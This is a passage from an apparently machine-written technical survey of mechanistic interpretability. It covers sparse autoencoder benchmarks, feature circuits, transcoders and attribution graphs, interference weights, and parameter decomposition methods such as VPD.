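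A dictionary could cheat by having one latent for every combination of names and positions, because swapping that latent would replace everything at once. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. If r is the reconstruction without its constant term, the share of a latent with strength z_i and direction d_i is

(z_i d_i · r) / ‖r‖²,

and the shares of all the active latents add up to 1.

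Gated and TopK dictionaries came close to the labelled dictionary of mean differences described earlier, while ordinary ones did much worse. A dictionary with its decoder frozen at its random starting directions also did significantly worse than the trained ones. This test detects a difference that RAVEL can miss, probably because the test allows only two latents. RAVEL allows any number, so it can combine many poor directions into a good edit. However, the successful dictionaries were trained only on sentences of this one type.

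### Tests with known answers

In a board game, researchers know many of the facts that a model might represent. Karvonen and others compared latents from chess and Othello models with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and with simple strategic patterns. This gave them an outside standard for both specificity and sensitivity. But Makelov and colleagues caution that the model may not compute with the facts that people find meaningful. If no latent matches "knight on f3", the dictionary may have missed a feature that the model uses, or the model may track the position in another way.

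Synthetic data removes this uncertainty because the researchers choose the features. Korznikov and colleagues gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four kinds of dictionary with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. Twenty directions chosen from 3,200 can approximate most activations in 100 dimensions, even if every direction is wrong. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable.

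When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. A dictionary can reconstruct most of the signal while missing nearly every feature, partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity in this setup.

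These figures may not hold for language models. Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features typically add a false signal of √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a reading. The same 20 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would add only about 0.09. But the synthetic features were independent of one another, which should have made them easier to find than real ones. TopK's advantage did not hold on Gemma, where partly random TopK dictionaries still scored close to trained ones.

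Researchers can also use data with known features to test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the tests in SAEBench with synthetic activations made from 16,384 features, many of which could be active only when a more general one was. The audit compared 35 trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents with an "oracle" whose latents were the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right strengths. A valid test should therefore rank the oracle first.

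In the test that removes a spurious correlation, such as one between gender and profession, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries at the standard setting of ten removed latents. With 500 latents removed, the rank correlation between the score and the match to the true directions was −0.64, so dictionaries that matched the true directions better tended to score lower. One possible reason is that the oracle keeps each feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents also removes nine unrelated features.

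Probing with a few latents was more dependable. Its accuracy generally rose as the dictionary matched the true directions more closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87. But on single features, a probe with 16 latents was more than 99% accurate for almost every trained dictionary, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore easier to identify a bad dictionary with this test than to choose between two decent ones.

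The audit found the same weakness on Gemma-2-2B, where it compared four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each version once could easily publish an improvement that came from the seed.

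RAVEL's combined score was among the most repeatable, varying by only 0.2% across the audit's reruns on one dictionary. The audit could not check the score against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. RAVEL also gave trained and soft-frozen dictionaries nearly the same score, so a repeatable score can still fail to separate them clearly.

### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

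If latents matched the features a model uses, one might expect them to be good for detecting and changing those features. The audit of SAEBench summarises several results from 2025 in which they performed worse than hoped. Kantamneni and others compared probes trained on latents with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. The probes on latents did worse when labelled examples were scarce, when labels contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data. Jedryszek and Crook describe the same study a little more favourably, noting that latents sometimes did better on individual datasets.

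Wu and others found in their AxBench comparison that sparse autoencoders were worse for steering than prompting or a mean-difference direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on a safety-related probing task, and announced in the same post that it was giving them lower priority.

These comparisons help in choosing a tool, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the latents are features of the network. A probe is trained on labels for the one property it must detect. A dictionary is trained without labels, must divide its latents among everything in the text, and loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. It could therefore do worse than a probe even if every latent matched a feature, or do better only because its latents happened to suit the task. The gap is not inevitable, at least when the training data fit the task closely,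 since the Gated and TopK dictionaries nearly matched a labelled dictionary on the GPT-2 task.

Dictionaries still have an advantage for properties that nobody has named, but this use relies more on the latents themselves, because there is no label to check them against.

### Real units or useful descriptions?

The strong, realist view is that a network has one true list of features. Paulo and Belrose argue that many researchers' hopes for sparse autoencoders seem to assume this. They quote Elhage and others, who hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah, who hoped that doing so might make it possible to check that "a model will never lie".

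Their own view is pragmatic and closer to the weak form. They treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which one can divide further. Barez and colleagues describe a similar contrast in the field between "pragmatic" work that targets proxy tasks for safety and "ambitious" work that aims to understand mechanisms completely.

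Realists can accept that current dictionaries contain many artefacts and still point to the latents that appear in nearly all of 96 runs. Jedryszek and Crook mention a related result by Martin-Linares and Ling, who repeatedly retrained a dictionary and kept the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. A core of 197 out of about 65,000 latents persisted from one cycle to the next. Such stable cores would be hard to explain if the choice of latents were arbitrary.

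However, latents can also be stable across runs because every run shares a training objective, which can produce the same artefact each time. If red triangles are common enough, the sparsity penalty will favour a "red triangle" latent in every run, whether or not the network uses the combination. Absorption can recur across runs for the same reason. A realist therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the shared objective, such as agreement between methods with different penalties, or successful predictions of how later layers will respond to new edits.

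The pragmatic view avoids this burden but gives up some of the appeal of the realist hope. With a complete list of features, someone could search for deception and draw a conclusion from finding none. But a dictionary may lack a "deception" latent only because this run divided the space differently, if it is just one useful description among several.

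## How does attribution link a model's parts to features?

Attribution often means identifying which parts of the input affected the output, such as the pixels that led a classifier to label an image as a cat. Attribution to a model's parts instead scores how much each neuron, latent or direction inside the network contributes to the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues note in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) that attribution to the input shows where a vision model focuses but not what it has learned. If a heat map highlights a cat's whiskers, the network might have a whisker detector, a cat-face detector or a detector for thin lines. To link a part to a feature, researchers need evidence of what the part responds to as well as a measure of what it contributes.

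### Four ways to score a part

Suppose a language model has to continue "The teacher". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and let a be the activation of one part of the model, such as a neuron or a latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives several formulas for the effect of a on m. In the table, a′ is the same part's activation on a second input, "The teachers", and m(a → v) is the value of m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that part's activation set to v.

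| Method | Score | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | m(a → 0) − m | One run per part | Would the output change without this part? |
| Activation patching | m(a → a′) − m | One run per part, plus one to record every a′ | Would the output change if this part behaved as it does on the other input? |
| Gradient approximation | (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a | Two forward runs and one backward run for all parts together | What would patching do if small and large changes had proportional effects? |
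| Integrated gradients | (a′ − a) × the average of ∂m/∂a at N points between a and a′ | About N backward runs for each layer | How much of the change does this part account for along a path between the two inputs? |

Researchers often ablate a part by setting it to its average instead of zero, because its activation may never be zero when the model runs normally. Patching, which replaces the part's activation with its value on another input, is more specific than either kind of ablation. For example, a latent for schools has about the same activation on "The teacher" and "The teachers", so patching between them gives it a score near zero, while ablating it might change the output for reasons unrelated to grammar.

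The gradient approximation makes scoring millions of parts feasible, but it can be wrong where the model's response is nonlinear. Marks and colleagues found that it was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with N = 10 steps.

Attribution methods can disagree about whether a part affects the output at all. For example, if y = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1, setting either part to zero leaves y at 1, so ablation gives each part a score of zero. Both gradients are also zero, because a + b is 2 and a small change in either part keeps the sum above 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope for each part as both rise together from zero. At a fraction α of the way, y = min(1, 2α), and the slope with respect to each part is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 0.5, so each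 part gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the total change in y.

All these answers are correct. Removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, small changes do not affect it, and the two parts together still raised it from 0 to 1. But the equal split depends on the path. If we raise a from zero while b stays at 1, y never changes and a gets zero attribution. Someone who removes parts one at a time could conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces y to zero.

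### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues used these scores to find circuits whose parts are sparse autoencoder latents. Since a reconstruction is never perfect, they kept the error ε and wrote each activation exactly as

h = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + ε.

One can then patch both the latents and the error term ε as parts of the model. The researchers did this throughout Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to study how the models choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model must prefer "does" to "do" despite the plural "managers". They scored every latent and error term on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept those that scored above a threshold. They scored the connections between them in a similar way.

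To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. For Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The tests left out the earliest third of the circuit, since the early layers process particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

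These numbers exaggerate the advantage of latents, because some of the nodes are error terms. An error node is a vector with one entry for each of the layer's dimensions, so Marks and colleagues say that it cannot be compared fairly with a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits the researchers interpreted in detail were also less complete, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In these circuits, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote a matching verb. Latents that detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" help carry the information past it.

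A second experiment is more persuasive because it used the circuit to change how a classifier generalises. The researchers trained classifiers on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found the latents that contributed to each classifier's decisions, read the texts that activated them, and removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the profession. For Pythia, they removed 55 of 67 latents.

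Removing latents raised the Pythia classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected if it ignored gender. After further training on the same biased biographies, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing random latents had almost no effect. Removing the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender cue, which the researchers chose using balanced labels, raised accuracy only to 75.5%. For Gemma, removing latents raised accuracy less, from 67.7% to 76.0%, but further training raised it to 95.0%.

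The researchers had no examples that separated gender from profession when they chose the latents, so their labels amounted to a prediction about new cases, which results on the balanced set confirmed. This requires only that removing the latents affects gender much more than profession, not that they are the network's true units.

The same method can find circuits for behaviours that nobody chose in advance. Marks and colleagues grouped text automatically by how Pythia-70M predicted the next token, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group consisted of sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Its circuit contained both latents for counting upwards in general and latents that copied a number seen earlier after the same word, although continuing such a sequence looks like a single skill.

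### Are ordinary neurons enough?

The figure of 1,500 neurons depends partly on how Marks and colleagues defined a neuron. They counted any coordinate of a layer's vector, including coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this definition put neurons at a disadvantage. The axes have a special role inside an MLP but not in the residual stream, and another set of weights has already mapped the MLP's output into the residual stream's space. On the same grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the MLP's inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

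Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient there is about 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the entire output. RelP instead holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, so the input gets credit for exactly 1.76. For min(1, a + b), RelP would treat the limit as multiplication by 1/2 and give each part 0.5. These scores match those from integrated gradients but need only one backward run.

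With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the grammatical behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. These circuits were about as small as circuits made of latents, even though the latent circuits could include error nodes. Neurons are also the model's own parts, so using them requires no trained dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error.

A small circuit may still be difficult to interpret. Crowdworkers in a study by Marks and colleagues found latents significantly more interpretable than neurons. A polysemantic neuron might have a clear role in sentences built from a grammatical template and a different role elsewhere. The result therefore weakens the case for needing a dictionary to find a small circuit more than the case for needing one to understand it. It also shows that researchers cannot identify a model's true units from high faithfulness, since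 circuits made of different parts can account for the same behaviour.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

The circuits described so far explain a model's behavior only on particular inputs or on average over a set of inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this limitation with a latent for Polish surnames. Patching might show that, on one text, this latent activates another latent after the next MLP. It would not show whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would too. The strength of the connection changes with the input because the signal passes through many nonlinear neurons.

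A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input x, it learns to predict the MLP's output:

z_i = ReLU(u_i · x + b_i)

TC(x) = c + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

Training the transcoder (TC) minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on the latents' strengths z_i. Each latent has an input direction u_i, which determines when it fires, and an output direction d_i, which it adds to the residual stream.

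This gives a simple rule for attribution. When a latent t in a later transcoder reads the residual stream, the stream is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, so

x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + other terms.

The target latent calculates u_t · x + b_t and fires if the result is positive. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, source i contributes

z_i × (d_i · u_t)

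along the direct path through the residual stream, leaving aside the rescaling step. The strength z_i depends on the input, but the overlap d_i · u_t depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all inputs.

Suppose one source has strength 3 and overlap 0.4, and another has strength 2 and overlap −0.3. The part of the earlier MLP outputs that the transcoders failed to reproduce contributes 0.5, and the target's bias is −0.2. The total is

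3 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.3) + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9,

so the target fires with strength 0.9. Without the source that contributes 1.2, the total would be −0.3 and the target would be silent. Removing that source therefore lowers the target's strength by only 0.9, less than its contribution, because the strength cannot fall below zero. Without the error, the target would still fire, but with a strength of 0.4.

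An overlap of 0.4 also does not mean that the source always activates the target, because activation depends on the other sources and the bias. Shi and colleagues add that the overlap is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP accurately. Nobody has derived a limit on how much imitation errors can distort the attributions.

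The same calculation can show which words activate a latent without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the overlap between GPT-2's initial vector for each token and the latent's input direction. For one latent, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of surnames, mostly Polish and other European ones.

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents. But Shi and colleagues point out that Gemma Scope found transcoders strictly worse than autoencoders at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each group may have tuned its own preferred method more carefully.

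### Building an attribution graph

In 2025, Ameisen and others combined such attributions into graphs that trace an answer back to the prompt. In a well-studied example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the answer, Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. An attribution graph can show which of these the model does.

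Ordinary transcoders tend to make such graphs repetitive. If a "Texas" feature persists through ten layers, each layer's transcoder may learn its own latent for it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single latent can represent the persistent feature. This takes many more weights, because the latents in a 16-layer model need 136 sets of output directions instead of 16. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

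With trained transcoders, researchers build a graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's output, and add an error node for the difference from the real output.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from other tokens, and the scale factors in the normalisation steps. Signals now travel from one latent to the next in a linear way.
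4. Choose a target, such as the score for "Austin", and calculate how much each active latent, error node and input token contributes to it. A single backward run gives all these contributions.
5. Treat the most important sources as new targets and repeat, working back towards the prompt.
6. Prune nodes and connections with little influence on the final target.
7. Group latents that play similar roles.
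8. Change the activations of a group while the model runs, and check whether later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted this procedure to FLUX.1, a model that generates pictures from text in several steps. A typical graph for one latent, at one position in the picture and one step of generation, had about 10,000 nodes. Building it took about 40 minutes on one H100, even with a limit of 1,000 backward runs. Merging nodes for the same latent at different positions reduced the graph to 900 to 1,000 nodes, but hundreds of thousands of connections remained.

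To prune the graph, Mazur and colleagues then ranked its nodes by the combined strength of all their paths to the target. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40% of the target's, A's path through B counts for 20%. They kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of this influence and the connections that accounted for 98% of what remained. This reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of connections by a factor of about ten.

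A few hundred nodes are still too many to follow, so researchers usually sort them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step for graphs made of neurons. They described each neuron by the input tokens that contributed to it and the output tokens it contributed to. An algorithm grouped neurons with similar profiles, and language models wrote and tested a label for each group. They still chose the number of groups by hand. Earlier graphs for the question about Dallas, made with transcoders for Claude Haiku and with neurons for Llama 3.1 8B, showed both models retrieving the state before its capital. The automated method also produced an interpretable circuit for Llama.

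Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. The error nodes ensure that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on the chosen prompt, even if the transcoders are poor. The output would match even if the transcoders reproduced nothing, because the error nodes would carry the whole signal. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is good. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the influence passes through latents instead of error nodes.

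The interventions in the last step are therefore essential. Mazur and colleagues searched freely for promising cases, inspecting about 2,000 latents and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. In ten experiments, people compared the original and altered pictures without knowing which was which. Intervening on latents chosen from a graph corrected the model's bias towards an object's usual colour more often than intervening on the target latent alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on latents chosen because they were active at the same time, so the graph contained useful information beyond which latents tend to fire together.

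### Finding graffiti in a freight car classifier

A vision transformer processes hundreds of patches per picture, so tracing every interaction between them would produce an enormous graph. Kim and colleagues avoided this by following only the residual stream. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, averaged each latent over all patches, and connected latents in neighbouring layers. The importance of the connection from a latent u to a later latent d is

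(u − u_0) × ∂d/∂u × ∂m/∂d,

where m is the score of the predicted class and u_0 is the median activation of u. This estimates how much of the score depends on u through d alone.

The method first selects the most important latents in the final layer, then works backward, selecting in each earlier layer the latents most strongly connected to those already selected. The earlier approach selected latents by their total effect, so it could include latents that influence the output through routes outside the circuit. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers adapted a method for correcting them.

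For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, latents for the colour green dominated the circuit up to layer 5. Latents for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and latents for round fruit by layer 8, and a latent in layer 9 fired only on Granny Smiths. The same method can trace a latent instead of a class. A latent for the upper half of a curve received input from line and simpler curve detectors, which depended on colour contrasts. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 have a similar structure, although that network has no attention.

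The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results across circuit sizes. In a standard vision transformer, faithfulness was 65% with the simplest method, 74% when they selected latents by their connections, and 94% when they also corrected the gradients. Randomly selected latents scored 30%, and the best neuron circuits scored 61%. These neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so Arora and colleagues' objection may apply to this comparison too.

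Another test checked the connections between a circuit's latents. When the researchers removed a circuit's latents from one layer, its latents in later layers lost 54.5% of their activation on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The selected connections therefore have a real effect, but much of the reduction also occurs with latents chosen at random.

The most useful result was about misleading cues. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and classifiers can treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. In the circuit for one such photograph, a last-layer latent for freight cars received input from latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven classes with known problems, Kim and colleagues looked at one photograph, identified the latent for the misleading cue, and removed it.

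They measured the result with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher class score to a random picture of the real object than to a random picture containing only the cue. Removing a latent found from a single photograph helped on many others, raising AUC from 0.854 to 0.904 on average, while overall accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analysed all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917.

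The seven classes were already known to have misleading cues, so the researchers knew what to look for. The experiment does not show how often they would notice an unsuspected cue or mistake a useful latent for a misleading one. The method also skips the attention and MLP layers, so it can show that graffiti contributes to "freight car" but not how the network combines the two.

### Tracing pictures and words together

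In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about pictures. The model converts each picture into 256 tokens and processes them together with the words of the prompt. The researchers used both text and pictures to train a transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLP layers.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the latents for the appearance of Mars and activated those for Earth, found in a second graph. Later latents and the model's answer then changed to match Earth. The picture of Mars also activated latents for space shuttles, although it showed none. Latents that combined the appearance of something with its meaning emerged only from about layer 20.

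Yang and colleagues also examined why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. In their graph, latents for hands strongly activated a circuit for "five", while latents for the digit 6 were no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model had latents for visual counting, but the association between hands and five seems to have outweighed them.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than for the freight cars. The researchers grouped the latents by hand and judged the results of interventions by inspection, in a single model. They also replaced the MLPs with transcoders when they intervened, so the original model might respond differently. Larger tests are difficult because it took about 20 hours on an H100 to collect the examples needed to interpret one graph with about 1,000 latents, many of which were near-duplicates. When the model added digits shown in a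 picture, the researchers also could not easily tell whether a latent helped to calculate the sum or only represented the result.

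## Can a network's weights be divided up by feature?

An attribution graph explains one output at a time. A network's weights are the same for every input, so an account of which weights serve which features would cover all inputs. It would also describe the network's own parts, whereas autoencoders and transcoders are separate networks fitted to activations, which are only the results of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this mismatch makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the model, or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data.

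### Connections that come from overlap

One plan is to find the feature directions first and then calculate how strongly the weights connect each pair. Suppose a weight matrix connects whiskers to "cat" with strength 1 and does nothing else. As before, whiskers lie along (0.6, 0.8) and ears along (1, 0). If we send the whisker direction through the matrix and measure the result along the "cat" direction, we get 1. If we send the ear direction through, we get 0.6, although the matrix contains no separate connection from ears to "cat". In general, for feature directions of length 1, the reading from A to B is

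real(A → B) + the sum over all other pairs of real(C → D) × overlap(A, C) × overlap(B, D).

With thousands of features in superposition, this sum has millions of terms.

Olah, Turner and Conerly call the spurious part an interference weight in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). Interference weights affect the network, since an ear raises the "cat" score by 0.6 in the example. But they exist only because features share dimensions, and they don't reduce the network's error and can increase it.

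Their first toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reads them back out, so each feature should connect only to itself. When they trained it from two seeds, the real connections were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. Discarding small weights would mostly separate real connections from interference here, but not in a small language model that Anthropic had studied earlier, where the real and spurious connections of one latent overlapped in size.

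To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained networks to compute y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1), where A is a table of known connections, most of them zero. They squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The learned weights for real connections covered much the same range as the weights for connections absent from A, so any cutoff would discard some real connections or keep some false ones. The effect required a carefully chosen A and disappeared when training ran to convergence. They describe the work as very preliminary.

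A better test removes one connection at a time and checks whether the network's error rises. This takes a lot of compute, because 10 million latents have 10^14 possible connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a sequel, applies the test to a one-layer transformer with only 2.9 million parameters. It describes the MLP with a transcoder and lists all of the roughly 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

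The token "IN" has its largest connection to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes it worse. The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E", because its other paths strongly favour that letter over "utions".

Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so the problem extends beyond toy networks. Ranking connections by their estimated effect on the output worked better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that better units than their transcoder's latents would need fewer connections.

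### Reading a latent through the weights

Some readings of this kind are still informative. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used them to work out, without running the model on any text, what a latent does. Comparing a latent's encoder direction with the model's initial vector for each token shows which tokens tend to activate it, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for Polish surnames. Comparing its decoder direction with the vectors that produce the output scores shows which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng also passed the decoder direction through the next layer's attention weights to see whether the latent changes where the model attends, which the texts that activate it would not reveal.

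The researchers called a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models met these criteria on the output side, averaged over layers, and the share was lowest in the middle layers. The exact share means little, because the researchers set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer.

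The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that passed on the input side was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, it rose from near zero to more than 50% at the last layer. Latents therefore tend to recognise particular tokens in early layers and predict them in late layers.

To check these readings, Liu and Deng removed semantic latents while the model ran and measured the change in the score of the token that each promoted most. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, the score changed more than when they removed a non-semantic latent of matched size. This partly follows from how they selected the latents, since a semantic latent writes along the direction of its own top token. The result also doesn't show that the connection is useful to the model, because the connection from "IN"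 to "utions" would look just as real in a table of scores.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A weight matrix can also be written as a sum of pairs of directions, one for reading and one for writing. This is the starting point of parameter decomposition, which needs no dictionary of latents. It splits each matrix W into components:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ.

Component c measures the activation h along v_c and adds (v_c · h) u_c to the output. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call the components subcomponents because several may belong to the same mechanism, but mostly analysed them one at a time.

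Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is a weak constraint, as a similar requirement was for the neuron subunits of Bağcı and colleagues. Parameter decomposition therefore also requires each component to be simple, few components to be necessary on any one input, and the unnecessary ones to be removable in any combination.

Components are unnecessary only if they can be removed in any combination without changing the network's output, because the effects of two components can cancel out. Suppose one component raises the score for "cat" by 1 on some photograph and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unnecessary components together would wrongly dismiss them. Removing either one alone changes the score, which shows that both are in use.

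This requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. For each training text, one could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that text, then add one last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. Keeping only the component for a given text would then give the right output, but the decomposition would be unrelated to how the network works. It fails the requirement because switching the components for other texts back on at random would spoil the output.

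### From APD to VPD

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used attribution scores to estimate which components are needed to process an input. These scores can miss parts whose effects saturate, as with min(1, a + b). APD also stored each component as a complete set of weights, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times as much memory as the network.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses the much smaller components described above, each of which belongs to a single matrix. It also replaces attribution with removal. A second network predicts the importance g_c of each component, from 0 to 1, for every token. SPD then runs the original network with the weights

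W′ = m_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + m_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …,

where each m_c is a random number between g_c and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays intact, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or nearly vanish. Training reduces both the change in the output and the total importance. SPD worked in toy models, where researchers knew the right answer, and others applied it to a single layer of GPT-2.

Randomly removing components rarely tests the most damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 unimportant components each shift an output score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing each with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.16, because the shifts mostly cancel. Removing only the 500 that lower the score raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without guarding against such cases, a deliberate search could find removals that made the reconstruction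 worse than random.

Their adversarial version, VPD, therefore includes an opponent that searches for the most damaging removals during training, and it trains the components to withstand them. It also corrects a second fault. A single component can combine two unrelated jobs that the network does on different tokens, and splitting it would not reduce the total importance. VPD adds a penalty that grows with

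s × log₂(1 + s),

where s is the number of tokens in a batch on which the component is important. A component with s = 1,000 has a value of about 9,970, while two components with s = 500 have a combined value of about 8,970, so training favours the split.

### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 205 were important on an average token. The network that predicts importance is larger than the language model itself, with roughly 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions.

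The number of components VPD uses seems to depend on the network rather than on how many the researcher makes available. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components available, from about 19,500 to 156,000. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. (A looser cutoff gives about 10,000 in the main run.) Transcoders trained on the same model, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

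Although the number of components is stable, different runs do not find the same ones. When the researchers changed only the random seed and matched each component with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions separately, and 0.28 for whole components. For ordinary single-layer transcoders, the similarity between latents was 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the number of components could be a property of the network even though no single decomposition is the correct one.

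The important components also do not fully reproduce the model. When only components of nonzero importance were kept, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of active units did worse. Transcoders trained directly on the model's output could do better than VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Some that were trained only on the model's original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations altered by earlier transcoders. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test.

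A language model judge rated the components about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored very low importance values. Some components still had two unrelated roles, depending on whether the activation pointed along the reading direction or against it.

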